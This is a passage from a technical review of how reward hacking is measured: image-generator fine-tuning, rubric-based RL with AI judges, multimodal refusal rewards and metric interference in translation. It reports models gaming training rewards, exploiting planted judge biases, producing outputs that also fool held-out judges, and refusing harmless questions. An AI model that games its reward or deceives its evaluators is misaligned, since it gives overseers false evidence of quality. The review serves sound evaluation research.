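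A single preference question also hides cases where an output is better on one aspect and worse on another. Ba and colleagues' annotators considered both prompt fidelity and visual appeal, but the paper reports one win rate, which depends on how each annotator weighed the two.

Quick votes probably favour eye-catching images. Ban and colleagues trained their preference reward on about five million Arena votes and found that it captured general appeal but largely missed whether every requested object was present. Generators trained with it also added garbled lettering, or drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration. If voters had consistently voted against images with these faults, the reward model would have been more likely to learn to penalise them. A rate could therefore match quick votes perfectly and still miss faults that bother someone who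 looks for longer.

Slower rating has its own bias. Jin and colleagues gave annotators a rubric with 15 to 20 example images for each score on each dimension, had them compare images from the same prompt, and sent the results to reviewers. This makes the ratings more consistent partly by teaching annotators the authors' idea of quality.

People who see one image per model also can't notice a loss of variety, and the joint rates don't measure it either. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) does not use ImageReward or PickScore to measure reward hacking because they too miss a loss of variety. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* showed people sets of four images and asked about diversity separately.

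### How to test the rates properly

A direct test would generate a baseline image and a tuned image for each of several thousand prompts, then count how many of the four rewards went up in each pair. Ignoring ties, this gives five groups, from joint collapses (no rewards went up) to dominations (all four did), with three mixed groups in between. People would then judge a random sample of pairs from each group without knowing the scores or which model made which image. They would say which image in each pair is better, or that the two are about the same, with separate questions about fidelity, appeal and visible faults.

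Breaking these answers down by the five groups would show how often people prefer the dominations and dislike the collapses. It would also show how many of the images they find worse are in the mixed groups. If people found 20% of all the tuned images worse, a JCR₄ of 2.39% would mean that joint collapses made up at most 12% of those.

JDR should also be compared with its best single component. This means checking whether, among images whose HP score rose, people prefer the ones that also gained on the other three rewards. If they don't, the HP win rate alone would be enough.

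Joint collapses are so rare that their number determines the size of the study. Suppose people really prefer the tuned image in 70% of one group and 50% of another. Disagreement between raters makes this difference look smaller. If two raters agree on 65% of pairs, and their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, each rater matches the consensus about 77% of the time, and the majority of five raters matches it about 92% of the time. The 20-point difference would then appear as about 11 points with one rater per image and 17 with five.

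The study needs about 320 images per group with one rater each, or 130 with five, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At a JCR₄ of 2.39%, finding 130 joint collapses takes about 5,400 prompts. But people would judge only 130 pairs from each group, or 650 in total, which comes to 3,250 judgements with five raters per pair. This is feasible, since Shen and colleagues collected about 2,500 ratings for each model. The results would need reweighting to estimate overall figures, because collapses make up a far larger share of the sample than of the full set.

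These numbers are a minimum, because each rater judges many images and brings the same habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for this raised the ideal number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another. It would help to spread the work over many raters and use a statistical model with separate effects for raters and items, as *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) did for ratings of dialogues.

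An AI judge could do some of the labelling if it first passed a test like the one from Omar and colleagues. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI's label and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth of its original level, so human agreement of 0.3 could fall to no less than 0.23. About 100 items are often enough for the test. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, even with the best prompting technique for each judge, 95 of 201 combinations passed.

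The same test could treat the joint outcome as a rater, counting "mixed" as "about the same". At least 80% of outputs are mixed in Ba and colleagues' four-reward results, so the joint outcome would probably fail the test unless people also saw little difference in most pairs.

Testing whether JDR ranks whole models correctly requires more models rather than more images. *SHOE* (2026), which compares an automatic metric with human ratings in another area of computer vision, uses the Fisher method to calculate an interval around a rank correlation. Its correlation of 0.80 across 500 items has an interval from 0.77 to 0.83. The same method gives an interval from about −0.5 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.5 between JDR₂ and human preference across six models. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from zero would take at least 16 models, and more if the human win rates were as noisy as those from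 93 comparisons.

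## Experiments that use held-out evaluators in place of the truth

Human ratings cost too much to collect at every stage of a training run, so most experiments on reward hacking use another model's ratings instead. Researchers train a generator on one or more rewards, keep at least one evaluator out of training, and score successive versions of the generator with both the training rewards and the held-out evaluator. If the training reward keeps rising while the held-out score falls, they usually conclude that the generator is hacking the reward.

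That conclusion depends on the held-out evaluator, because both output quality and the evaluator's error can change during training. The held-out score can fall because quality dropped, or because the evaluator gives lower scores, for the same quality, to the kind of output the model now produces. If the score rises, the outputs may have improved, or the model may have found outputs that both the training reward and the held-out evaluator overrate.

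### Image generators trained on different rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro in four ways: on HPS, on the Grounding DINO object detector, on both together, and on a consistency reward from a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They tracked eight scores throughout training, so each reward also served as a held-out evaluator for the runs that did not train on it.

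Some scores rose and fell together. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic predictor but lowered the detector and consistency scores. Training on the detector or the consistency reward raised both of those scores but lowered HPS, the aesthetic predictor and DeQA, an image-quality model. Scores from three other evaluators, including PickScore, did not rise steadily in any run.

The choice of held-out evaluator could therefore have changed the conclusion. HPS training would have counted as a success if only the aesthetic predictor had been held out, but as a failure if only the detector had. The aesthetic predictor is also weak support for HPS, since both build on CLIP. A drop in a held-out score doesn't always mean hacking, either. The detector-trained model drew simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, which a developer who mainly wants the right objects might accept.

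Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly, because HPS still dominated the training and the over-saturation remained. Both rewards also miss some of the same faults. All four runs produced warped objects and duplicated limbs, and one picture merged a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues built another evaluator, ArtifactReward, which detects such faults more reliably than the existing rewards do. Its score did not rise meaningfully in any of the four runs.

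GPT-4o also rated the trained models on a benchmark called WISE. The table gives its ratings for two sizes of Janus-Pro, with about one billion and seven billion parameters.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
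| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Consistency reward | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

With the larger model, HPS training lowered realism and consistency, in line with the other evidence. With the smaller one, GPT-4o rated the HPS-trained model above the baseline on everything, including realism, although Hong and colleagues describe its pictures as unrealistic. The ratings fit two explanations. The small baseline may have been so poor that training made its pictures more realistic even while over-saturating them, or GPT-4o may overrate vivid images.

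The combination of HPS and the detector also looks better in GPT-4o's evaluation than in the training curves. On the larger model, it beat both single-reward versions on all three measures.

Adding ArtifactReward to that combination raised the realism score from 0.570 to 0.647 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.676 to 0.588. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, which is plausible. But they treat a falling aesthetic score as damage in the detector run and as a healthy correction here. Readers need some prior idea of what a held-out evaluator gets wrong to interpret its curve.

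### Evaluators that are only partly held out

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on narrower rewards. One set of runs rewarded legible text, as read by a text-recognition program, and the other high scores on GenEval, the benchmark that checks for the right objects. They generated four images for each of 200 unrelated prompts and scored the images with five "unseen" reward models. They also measured diversity as the average distance between images made from the same prompt.

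| Training | Training reward | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text 0.58, objects 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text, no drift penalty | 0.93 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Text, GARDO | 0.92 | 5.07 | 22.41 | 0.92 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Objects, no drift penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
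| Objects, constant penalty | 0.81 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Objects, GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Training on text without a penalty for drifting from the original model lowered the average scores from all five held-out evaluators. This is better evidence of damage than a drop in one score, but three of the evaluators build on CLIP, so the five probably provide well under five independent measurements. Training on objects lowered four of the five averages. The CLIP average rose slightly, perhaps because CLIP mainly measures whether the image matches the prompt.

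A constant drift penalty protected the held-out scores but slowed learning, and the GenEval score reached only 0.81 after the same 2,000 steps. GARDO instead applies the penalty to the roughly 10% of images whose training reward seems least reliable. These are the images that rank far higher within their batch on the training reward than on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

The aesthetic predictor and ImageReward therefore influence training, even though the model is not directly optimized to raise their scores. In the objects run, GARDO beat the baseline on both. Of the three evaluators with no role in training, it beat the baseline on CLIP but fell below it on PickScore and HPSv3. The differences are small, but they are what one would expect if using an evaluator to guide training inflates that evaluator's scores. GARDO did better than training with no penalty on all five evaluators,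 so it does seem to reduce the damage.

The benefit also shrank somewhat with longer training. He and colleagues extended the text run from 600 to 1,400 steps, which raised the text score from 0.92 to 0.96 but left scores on the aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv3 slightly below the baseline.

When GARDO was used with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, all five held-out averages ended above the baseline. But diversity, which none of those evaluators measures, fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57.

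### A rubric as a set of rewards

For open-ended text, the several rewards often come from a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. A medical rubric might ask whether the answer lists at least three symptoms and whether it advises seeing a doctor. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the training reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

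where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted sum of many yes-or-no rewards. The medical rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* have about 30 criteria each.

Such a reward can fail because the judge applies the rubric wrongly, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. To find the judge's errors, which they call verifier failure, they kept the rubric fixed and compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). To find gaps in the rubric, they asked the same panel to compare answers both with and without the rubric.

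The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions. In each field, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

Their main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the judge newly marks ten equally weighted criteria as met and all three members reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

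With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. For larger versions of the trained model, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rise may not be entirely due to more hacking. If the judge credits a criterion at one checkpoint, rejects it at the next and credits it again at the third, the criterion counts as newly credited at the third. When the model stops improving, genuine new credits become rare, and these borderline cases make up more of the total. The rate can then rise even if the number of wrongly credited criteria stays constant.

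An outside benchmark, HealthBench, suggests some real decline. It contains medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians, which GPT-4.1 used to score the responses. When the model was trained with the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. When trained with the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

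### How good the panel is

Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference but not as the truth, and they tested it against medical and science experts. They scored it by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
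| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so the experts might have sided with either on the 15–28% of the judge's new credits that the panel rejected. The weak judge was only about three to seven points behind the panel members in matching the experts, a much smaller gap than its disagreement with the panel suggests.

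Requiring unanimity did not help much either, probably because the three judges share errors. On another set of answers, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound because all three judges must reject a credit for it to count as exploitation. That would hold if wrong rejections were rare, but the comparison with experts does not rule out a fair number of them.

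The experts also judged answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, whereas the panel evaluated answers from a model trained to get high ratings from a judge. The panel's accuracy could be quite different on those answers.

### Complete answers with more errors

The second comparison gave a more worrying result. It used the medical model trained with the strong judge, where verifier failure was relatively mild. When the panel's three models had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the baseline's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the baseline's answers on 78.4%.

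They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several aspects of quality:

| Aspect | Baseline | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably explain this. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was for making true statements or leaving out unwanted content. The trained model met more of the criteria for including something, 42.5% against 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the criteria for truth and omission. Its answers nearly tripled in length, and longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones.

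Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, as they did not rebalance the rubrics and retrain. HealthBench gives some indirect support, because its rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench prompts, completeness rose by 0.84, factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality fell by only 0.24.

The instructions for judging without the rubric favoured the baseline's style. They made conciseness a separate aspect, required the judges to count false claims, and stated that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but no human ratings of these answers show whether doctors or patients would apply it as strictly.

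The two comparisons can differ even on whether training helped. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's rubric score rose from 0.246 to 0.360 by step 450, despite a late decline. The overall rating, given without the rubric, fell more than twice as much as it did in the run with the strong judge. A study that used only the rubric would have reported an improvement followed by a slight decline.

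### Scores that rise together and then separate

*Rubric Dropout* used a similar design with one stronger judge instead of a panel. It trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated them every 20 steps with both GPT-4o-mini and a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The evaluation prompts and their rubrics were also held out from training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded only these periodic tests because it costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

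Two measures summarise the results:

- The proxy–gold gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's score. "Proxy" refers to the training judge and "gold" to the stronger one.
- The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge marks as not met.

If every criterion counts equally, the gap between the two judges' pass rates equals the overclaim fraction (the share of criteria that only the weaker judge accepts) minus the share that only the stronger judge accepts. For the eight-billion-parameter model at step 600 of the medical run, these shares were 41.5% and 2.5%. The difference of 39 percentage points matches the gap between the weaker judge's pass rate of 87.7% and the stronger judge's 48.7%.

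On the medical test, the two scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

The gap between the two judges' scores is, by itself, weak evidence of quality. Like disagreement within a panel, it cancels out quality and leaves only the difference between the judges' errors. A model could improve while the gap widened if the training judge increasingly overrated it. *Rubric Dropout* therefore doesn't interpret the size of the gap, and relies on the stronger judge's score falling while the training judge's score rises.

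A judge's bias could produce that pattern if the bias depends on the outputs. For example, if the stronger judge dislikes heavily formatted answers and training makes them more common, its score could fall without any loss of useful content. A fixed bias in either judge could not produce the pattern, because it would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

The outputs make that less likely to be the full explanation, because they show damage that is visible without the stronger judge's verdict. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

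The proposed remedy randomly omits part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is always worth exploiting. Omitting about half of each rubric raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test.

Most settings had only one training run, and scores can vary by about three points between runs with the same settings. On the medical test, a four-billion-parameter model scored 23.2% after ordinary training and 26.2% after training with half the criteria left out. A repeat of the second run scored 23.1%, which erased the gain. The seven-point difference on the science test is larger than this variation, but the two-point difference on the medical test is not.

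A held-out judge can also miss hacking because the model fools it too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated graders, describes an experiment that trained models with judges that reason before giving a verdict. The trained model's outputs also fooled the gold judge, and reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark. In such a case, the training judge's scores and the gold judge's scores rise together, as they would if the writing had improved.

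### Counting failures output by output

The curves above are averages, so they don't show how many outputs got worse. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, counted individual failures by models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, in place of the truth and call it the oracle.

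The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's outputs that the oracle labels as hacking, for example a refusal to answer a harmless question. The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among prompts where the training reward scores the trained model's output above the baseline's:

reward hacking rate = P(hacking)

newly rewarded failure rate = P(hacking | training reward rose).

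Suppose the reward rises on 50 of 100 prompts, and the oracle flags 25 of those 50 outputs and 15 of the other 50 as hacked. The reward hacking rate is 40% (40 of 100), and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50% (25 of 50). Outputs that gained reward are more likely to be hacked than outputs that did not, of which 30% were hacked.

Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively creates failures, because the newly rewarded failure rate was the higher of the two in several of their runs. The comparison does not quite establish this, since the baseline in the example may already have failed on the same 25 prompts, and training may only have reworded bad answers so that they score better. A count of new failures would also have to require that the baseline's output was acceptable.

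The direct comparisons with the baseline are more informative. The oracle rated both outputs from 0 to 10, and these ratings give the average change in quality and the share of outputs that got worse. The table shows the results for a reward that checks answers against keywords from a reference answer.

| Model size | Reward hacking rate | Average change in quality | Outputs rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
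| 2 billion | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Average quality rose at every size, yet 26–42% of the outputs got worse. The same problem led Ba and colleagues to count joint outcomes for each image. Like JCR, though, the share of worse outputs needs a no-change value. Without that value, or the share of outputs rated better, it is unclear how much of the 26–42% comes from training.

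A cruder reward that scored only the output's form and favoured refusals did more obvious damage. Average quality fell at every model size, and even the 32-billion-parameter model got worse on 54.9% of prompts. Its reward hacking rate was only 18.3%, so the oracle rated many outputs as worse without labelling them as hacked.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether adding a check for visual evidence to the keyword reward helps. The check looked for mentions of things in the picture. The reward hacking rate rose at every model size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points, apparently because a model can mention an object without using the picture.

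On questions about charts, a similar check lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5% when an AI judge performed it. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. But the judge was the same model as the oracle. This is metric interference, the use of the same or related metrics both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The trained model may have learned what this judge accepts, so the drop is weak evidence of better answers. The evidence that the keyword check did harm is more convincing, because the oracle took no part in that training.

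The oracle also belongs to the same family, Qwen3-VL, as every model it judged, which could cause it to miss some of their mistakes. Yao and colleagues did not check its judgments against large-scale human ratings.

### Cases where the truth is known

When questions have checkable answers, accuracy can replace the held-out judge. Yao and colleagues, whose chart questions have such answers, trained a model with a reward for format alone. Reward rose 4.7-fold but accuracy rose only 1.1-fold, so most of the reward gain did not come from more correct answers.

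The oracle's results for this run were worse, with its quality ratings falling as the reward rose. Both measures can be right, because a model may give the correct number but invent the evidence for it. Still, someone who saw only the oracle's ratings could easily have concluded that the model was getting more answers wrong.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A program can check the answers in this kind of training, so a change in how a judge scores answers cannot explain the fall. The kind of divergence measured with held-out judges is therefore real, and it can last a long time without any sign of it in the training reward. This result makes the general pattern more believable, but it does not confirm any particular judge's curve.

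The book also covers a search agent trained on a reward with five components. After the agent hacked the combined reward, Verma made the reward depend on a correct answer. Ban and colleagues did something similar for images by letting a detected fault cancel a positive preference score. Images have no correct answer, so they had to rely on fault detectors.

Accuracy measured against known answers still has sampling error. In another of Verma's examples, a test on 36 questions ranked models in a different order from a test on 500. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about eight percentage points with 36 questions and two with 500.

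Researchers can also plant a bias in the training judge, so that they know part of the truth in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this. If the judge favours a certain phrase, for instance, researchers can count how often the phrase appears and don't need a stronger judge to notice it. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments in which models exploited six of eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 training steps. The models took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

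Planted faults give a clean test of how hacking starts and whether a measure responds to it, but researchers can plant only faults they have thought of. One reward favoured pictures of a bear's head on a human body, which nobody had designed it to do, and people had to look at the pictures to find that fault.

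## How reward models fail as evaluators

A held-out evaluator can replace human judgement only if its scores fall when outputs get worse. Several studies have tested evaluators on outputs with known faults or compared their choices with people's. An evaluator's accuracy depends heavily on which outputs it compares.

### Images with visible flaws

Hong and colleagues tested whether rewards penalize the warped objects and duplicated limbs that appeared in all their Janus-Pro training runs. They collected 202 pairs of generated images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human annotators had found structural flaws in only one. A reward earned one point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing for scoring the flawed image higher, so guessing would average 50%.

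| Evaluator | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Consistency reward | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (quality and prompt match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
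| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about seven percentage points. HPS and DeQA therefore did no better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did worse, favouring the flawed image more often than chance would explain.

The object detector, Grounding DINO, has a different weakness, which is that it misses most flaws. It gave both images the same score on 143 pairs, probably because it still detects a warped tennis racket as a tennis racket. It seldom rewards flaws, though, and on the other 59 pairs it scored the clean image higher 46 times (78%). HPS never tied and scored the flawed image higher almost half the time.

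In one published example, the prompt asked for a handbag to the left of a toaster. The flawed image scored higher than the clean one on HPS (0.290 against 0.227) and on the consistency reward (1.0 against 0.60), and the two tied on the detector. If the clean image came from the baseline and the flawed one from the tuned model, the flawed image would count as a joint domination across these three rewards despite its flaw.

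The test measures whether an evaluator notices structural flaws, which is narrower than predicting preferences. Paired images can also differ in colour or composition, and some viewers might prefer a striking picture with a bent chair leg to a dull one without. ArtifactReward's 80% may overstate its accuracy. It is a language model asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and Hong and colleagues tuned the wording of that question on about 200 images of this kind.

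### What the preference accuracies measure

Researchers usually quote higher accuracies for these rewards. Ba and colleagues relied on such figures, from their earlier paper on ICT and HP, when they called CLIP and HPS weak and ICT and HP strong. Each figure is an average over three kinds of image pair, and only one kind has human votes.

For each prompt, Ba and colleagues took two images from the Pick-a-Pic data, one that a user preferred and one that the user rejected. To add a third, they had a language model write a more detailed version of the prompt and gave that to a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They ranked the third image above the other two by rule, without asking people. The table shows how often, in percent, each reward agreed with this ranking.

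| Reward | Preferred over rejected (human votes) | Third image over preferred | Third image over rejected | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| HPS | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |
| HP | 65.0 | 100 | 100 | 88.5 |

(The reported averages for ICT and HP differ slightly from the means of their three figures, which are 88.2 and 88.3.)

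Measured against human votes, the four rewards used for the joint rates are within three points of each other, and HPS does better than both of the "strong" ones. PickScore, which was trained on the same collection of votes, does best. The lead that ICT and HP have comes from the third image, which they were trained to score highest. All the third images came from one generator and one style of prompt, so a reward could reach 100% just by detecting their look. People may well prefer these images, but experts checked 1,000 samples only for whether the prompts and images met the requirements.

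These figures also change the earlier estimate of JDR₄ for a model that improves every image. The estimate was about 34% with the averaged accuracies and independent errors, but it is about 18% with the accuracies on human votes. The second figure is probably too low, because some of the mismatches come from an unusual vote. Still, the expected JDR₄ depends heavily on the pairs used to measure accuracy.

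### Why accuracy does not carry over to optimised outputs

Even accuracy on real votes does not reliably predict what happens when a generator trains on the reward. CLIP and ICT predicted votes about equally well, but in the 2025 experiments, training on ICT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo's score on the object benchmark GenEval from 0.69 to 0.71, while training on CLIP made the generator collapse and lowered its score to 0.13. PickScore predicted votes best, but training on it lowered GenEval to 0.66, and people preferred the HP-trained model's images to the PickScore-trained model's in 61.7% of comparisons. The CLIP-trained model in the later study looks much closer to the baseline, probably because Ba and colleagues reported only each run's best checkpoint.

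Accuracy fails to carry over because training changes which images the reward has to judge. Suppose a reward picks the better image in 90% of ordinary pairs, but in only 20% of pairs where one image has a particular fault that it overrates. If that fault appears in 2% of the test pairs, the reward's overall accuracy is

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 88.6%,

so the weakness barely shows. But images with the fault get high scores, so training makes them more common. Once they appear in 60% of pairs, accuracy falls to

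0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 20% = 48%,

although the reward itself has not changed.

Training the reward model on more votes helps but does not remove such weaknesses. Ban and colleagues varied the number of votes used to train their preference reward, which they combined with two rewards for following the prompt. The tuned generator's win rate, according to an AI judge, rose from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 64.2% with about 5.6 million. When they trained the generator on the preference reward alone, the reward score kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell.

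The damage was greater on the second generator, Ideogram 4. After training on the preference reward and a check for legible text, even the best of five checkpoints had a win rate of only 26.6% with one AI judge and 28.5% with another. So training on a reward model built from millions of votes can still make a strong generator much worse, at least according to two AI judges.

### Metric interference in translation

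Machine translation researchers can study more closely what happens to evaluators after optimisation, because translation contests provide human ratings for the outputs of many systems. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied metric interference, which is the use of related metrics both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The paper covers the neural metrics COMET and BLEURT, which are trained to predict human ratings, and the lexical metrics BLEU and chrF, which count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference translation.

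In the main experiment, the language model Tower-v2-7B made 20 candidate translations of each sentence. A metric scored each candidate using the other candidates as reference translations, and the system kept the one with the best average score. The table gives the scores for English to Chinese.

| How the system chose its output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single output | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
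| Best by COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| Best by BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Selecting outputs by COMET score raised COMET by 1.2 points but lowered chrF by 3.5 and BLEU by 4.3. If neither system had used COMET to select its outputs, a COMET gain of this size would normally mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule probably overstates the improvement when outputs are selected by COMET score.

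They then looked at individual translations. As a baseline, they compared a larger and a smaller version of Tower, neither of which used a metric to choose its output. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of the change for more than 70% of translations. When they compared COMET-selected translations with ordinary ones, agreement fell to about 63%, and about a third of the translations gained on COMET but lost on chrF.

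Disagreement therefore rose only moderately, but most of it now favoured COMET. Translations with no change in chrF gained almost two COMET points on average. Compared with human ratings from the 2024 contest, COMET similarly overrated the translations it had been used to help select.

Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less strongly. BLEURT and COMET have a correlation of 0.75 across individual translations, probably because they have similar designs and training data. In the other three language directions tested, choosing by either metric raised both. A researcher who optimised for COMET and used BLEURT as the held-out evaluator would have seen what looked like independent confirmation of an improvement. HPS and PickScore, which both build on CLIP, could mislead in the same way.

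AI judges had the same problem. On Chinese-to-English translation, using the judge Prometheus 2 to choose outputs raised that judge's average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

Interference was weaker when a metric only selected training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples chosen from 10 million. Nearly all the metrics, including the lexical ones, rated models trained on metric-selected examples above one trained on a random sample. But each neural metric that selected data gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. Pombal and colleagues did not test using a metric as a training reward, so these effects may differ in size for image generators.

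### When metrics disagree

When neural and lexical metrics disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which group is wrong. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) had language models of five sizes generate up to 1,024 candidate translations per passage and kept the one that CometKiwi, a neural metric, scored highest. For six language pairs with plenty of training data, scores on other neural metrics kept rising as the number of candidates grew, while scores on the lexical metrics peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly.

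Human ratings supported the neural metrics. Four bilingual annotators rated English-to-Japanese translations of 50 passages for each model size. With 1,024 candidates instead of one, the smallest model's average rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2, and the largest model's from 69.4 to 74.6. With more candidates, the smallest model was rated above a single attempt by a model more than four times its size, but its lexical scores never passed the larger model's.

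For English to Icelandic, the neural metrics also rose with more candidates, while the lexical metrics fell sharply for every model except the largest. This time the lexical metrics fell because the translations got worse. Many outputs were garbled or switched into unrelated languages such as Chinese, and CometKiwi still gave them higher scores. Neural metrics can therefore rise and lexical metrics fall whether translations improve or become unreadable, and researchers had to read the translations to tell which had happened.

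### Correcting an affected metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings. It works in three steps:

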